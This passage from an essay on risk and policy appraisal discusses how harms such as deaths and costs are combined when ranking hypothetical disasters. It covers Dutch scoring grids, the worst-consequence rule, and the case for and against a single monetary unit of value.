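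Other exchange rates between harms are set within a single criterion. Dutch analysts score the vitality of the economy by looking up a combination of unemployment and public debt in a grid. A lasting rise of over 200,000 in unemployment scores D even if debt hardly changes, and so does a rise of more than ten percentage points in the debt ratio when unemployment hardly changes. Whoever drew up the grid had to decide how much debt is as bad as a given number of lost jobs.

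If all three invented disasters struck the Netherlands, the outbreak would score E for deaths and D for costs, the attack C for deaths and E for costs, and the extortion B for deaths and C for costs. Most of the extortion's two million victims would not count under the illness criterion, which covers only people who need urgent care or hospital treatment or have symptoms for more than a year. Two other criteria, on daily life and social impact, might capture some of their distress.

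If the regulator then applies the British principle that the most severe consequence determines the score, the outbreak and the attack tie at E. If the analysts had set every cost boundary ten times higher, which would imply €50 million per death, the attack would fall to D and the outbreak would be alone at the top. The ranking therefore depends on an exchange rate between deaths and money, even though nobody has converted one into the other.

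Taking the highest score also ignores the lower scores. If the outbreak cost nothing, it would still score E, so a measure that saved the whole $40 billion would not improve the outbreak's rating. Adding the scores would give credit for that saving, but the regulator would then have to decide whether a step from C to D in costs is as bad as the same step in deaths, and whether all 18 criteria matter equally.

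The scales stay free of weights only if nobody combines them. Ministers could see "E for deaths, D for costs" beside "C for deaths, E for costs" and judge between them. The Treasury recommends something close to this for policy appraisals, with a summary table that describes effects nobody can price beside the money totals. The table is meant to stop officials from deciding only by comparing benefit-cost ratios. Ministers then weigh the harms implicitly, and their weights may differ from one decision to the next.

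### The case for and against a single unit

Consistency is the best argument for a single unit. Suppose a government spends £50 million on a measure that prevents one death from cyberattacks and refuses £50 million for another that would prevent ten deaths from outbreaks. Moving the money would save nine more lives at no extra cost. If separate departments measured the two programmes on different scales, perhaps nobody would notice. There could be a good reason for the difference, such as a duty to people who never agreed to the risk, but with a common unit someone would have to state it.

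A single unit also makes decisions harder to manipulate. With 18 criteria and no rule for combining them, an official who has already chosen a project can emphasise whichever criteria favour it.

On the other hand, a single total can hide a disagreement about values. Two people may accept every estimate about the outbreak and the attack and still rank them differently because one values a healthy year at $100,000 and the other at $500,000. If they see only the total, they will probably argue about the estimates and may not discover that they disagree about the value of a healthy year.

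The more fundamental objection is that some harms should not be traded for money at all. Someone may hold that no saving can make up for a rigged election. Taken literally, this view gives a rigged election infinite weight. The government would have to spend any amount to remove a 1-in-a-billion chance of one, and almost every policy changes such chances a little. People who hold this view can avoid that conclusion by setting a limit on the probability, such as 1 in 1,000 per election, and weighing harms normally below it. They then have to choose the limit, but they don't have to put a money value on democracy.

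A regulator could also use a range of exchange rates instead of choosing one. At any price of a healthy year between $100,000 and $500,000, the extortion is the least severe of the three disasters if it happens, but the order of the outbreak and the attack changes at $259,000. The regulator could publish these results, though they would not give a full ranking, and a budget may still force a choice between the outbreak and the attack. Critics would then know to argue about whether a healthy year is worth more or less than $259,000.
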